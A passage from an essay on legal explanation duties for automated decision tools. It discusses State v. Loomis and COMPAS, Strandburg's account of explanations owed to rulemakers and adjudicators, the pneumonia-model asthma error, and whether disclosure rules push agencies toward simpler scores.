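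American courts have accepted more secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the judge had seen a score from COMPAS before sentencing Eric Loomis. The company that sold COMPAS kept its formula secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how it weighted the facts about him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that using the score didn't violate his right to due process, because he could check the answers that went into it and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive written warnings, including one that the weights are secret.

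A warning of this kind gives a judge no guidance on how to use the score. Suppose the formula raises the risk score of young defendants, and the judge also treats youth as a reason for a longer sentence. Youth then counts twice, and the judge can't correct for it without knowing how much it raised the score. The Wisconsin court relied on the judge to limit the score's influence, whereas the CJEU looked at how often banks followed credit scores in practice.

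### Explanations for the people who make the rules

The European cases concern explanations to the people a system judges. Strandburg, in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, argues that the people who run the system need explanations just as much. Large institutions divide the work among agenda setters, such as a legislature, who decide what the system is for; rulemakers, who turn those goals into criteria; and adjudicators, who apply the criteria to cases. Each group needs explanations from the others to hold them to account and coordinate with them.

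In the United States, a federal agency normally has to publish a proposed regulation with its reasons, invite comments and respond to the main criticisms. It must also explain later changes. Strandburg notes that having to write down reasons tends to improve them, because it exposes gaps and inconsistencies. An agency would go through this process to shift weight from one criterion to another in a regulation, much as OPTN consulted the public about its lung score.

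According to Strandburg, rulemakers can describe most of a trained system, and only the model's path from inputs to prediction is hard to explain. They can say which criteria they automated, which outcome the model predicts, which inputs it uses and how staff should combine its output with other information. They can also keep a record of the training data and the test results. She argues that trade secrecy shouldn't excuse them from describing the parts that belong to the rule itself, though agencies should normally keep the training data confidential to protect people's privacy.

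They lose the chance to read the rule and imagine where it will go wrong. Strandburg's best example is a project to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. A neural network did very well in tests. The researchers also built a less accurate model that they could read, and found that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Asthma patients with pneumonia are at high risk, but hospitals had routinely sent them to intensive care, so they had done well in the data. The network had presumably learned the same error from the same data. Nobody could tell what other errors it had learned, and the usual tests would not have revealed them.

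Adjudicators also lose out, because a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence needs to know what the recommendation already takes into account. A court can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit for drivers without knowing the reason for the figure, because it has no discretion to depart from it.

### Do disclosure duties favour simple scores?

Developers often choose a complex model because it fits the data better. But if the law requires a detailed explanation of every decision, a cautious administration may choose a short list of weights even when a complex model would make fewer mistakes. Everyone then gets an explanation, but the people whom the simpler score misjudges are worse off.

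The size of that loss depends on the task. In the hospital comparison described earlier, AgentScore's simple checklists did almost as well on average as precise weights, but a decision tree was clearly better at predicting kidney injury. Without that advantage, a hospital would miss more sick patients or wrongly flag more healthy ones. A better test result can also be misleading, as in the pneumonia project, where the network scored higher on data in which asthma looked safe.

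Strandburg also warns that if courts interpret explanation duties so strictly that no complex model can meet them, officials who want such models will look for reasons why the duties don't apply, and judges may accept those reasons. She suggests that this may already be happening, and cites *Loomis*, where a court seems to have treated a risk score as evidence instead of a rule that needs justifying. An administration can similarly avoid the French limits by having an official sign each decision. SCHUFA tried a version of this argument and lost, but only because the German court had found that a bank hardly ever lent to someone with a low score.

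She proposes that developers explain fully everything they can, and that whether the rest may stay obscure be decided case by case. She would leave that choice to the agenda setters, including the public where appropriate, because it means weighing a model's benefits against errors that nobody can foresee. The EU judgments leave room for this approach because they require an intelligible account of each result, not a simple model. The French rule for fully automated decisions leaves less room. Under it, an administration that can't explain its most accurate model in detail must use a simpler model or have a human decide.
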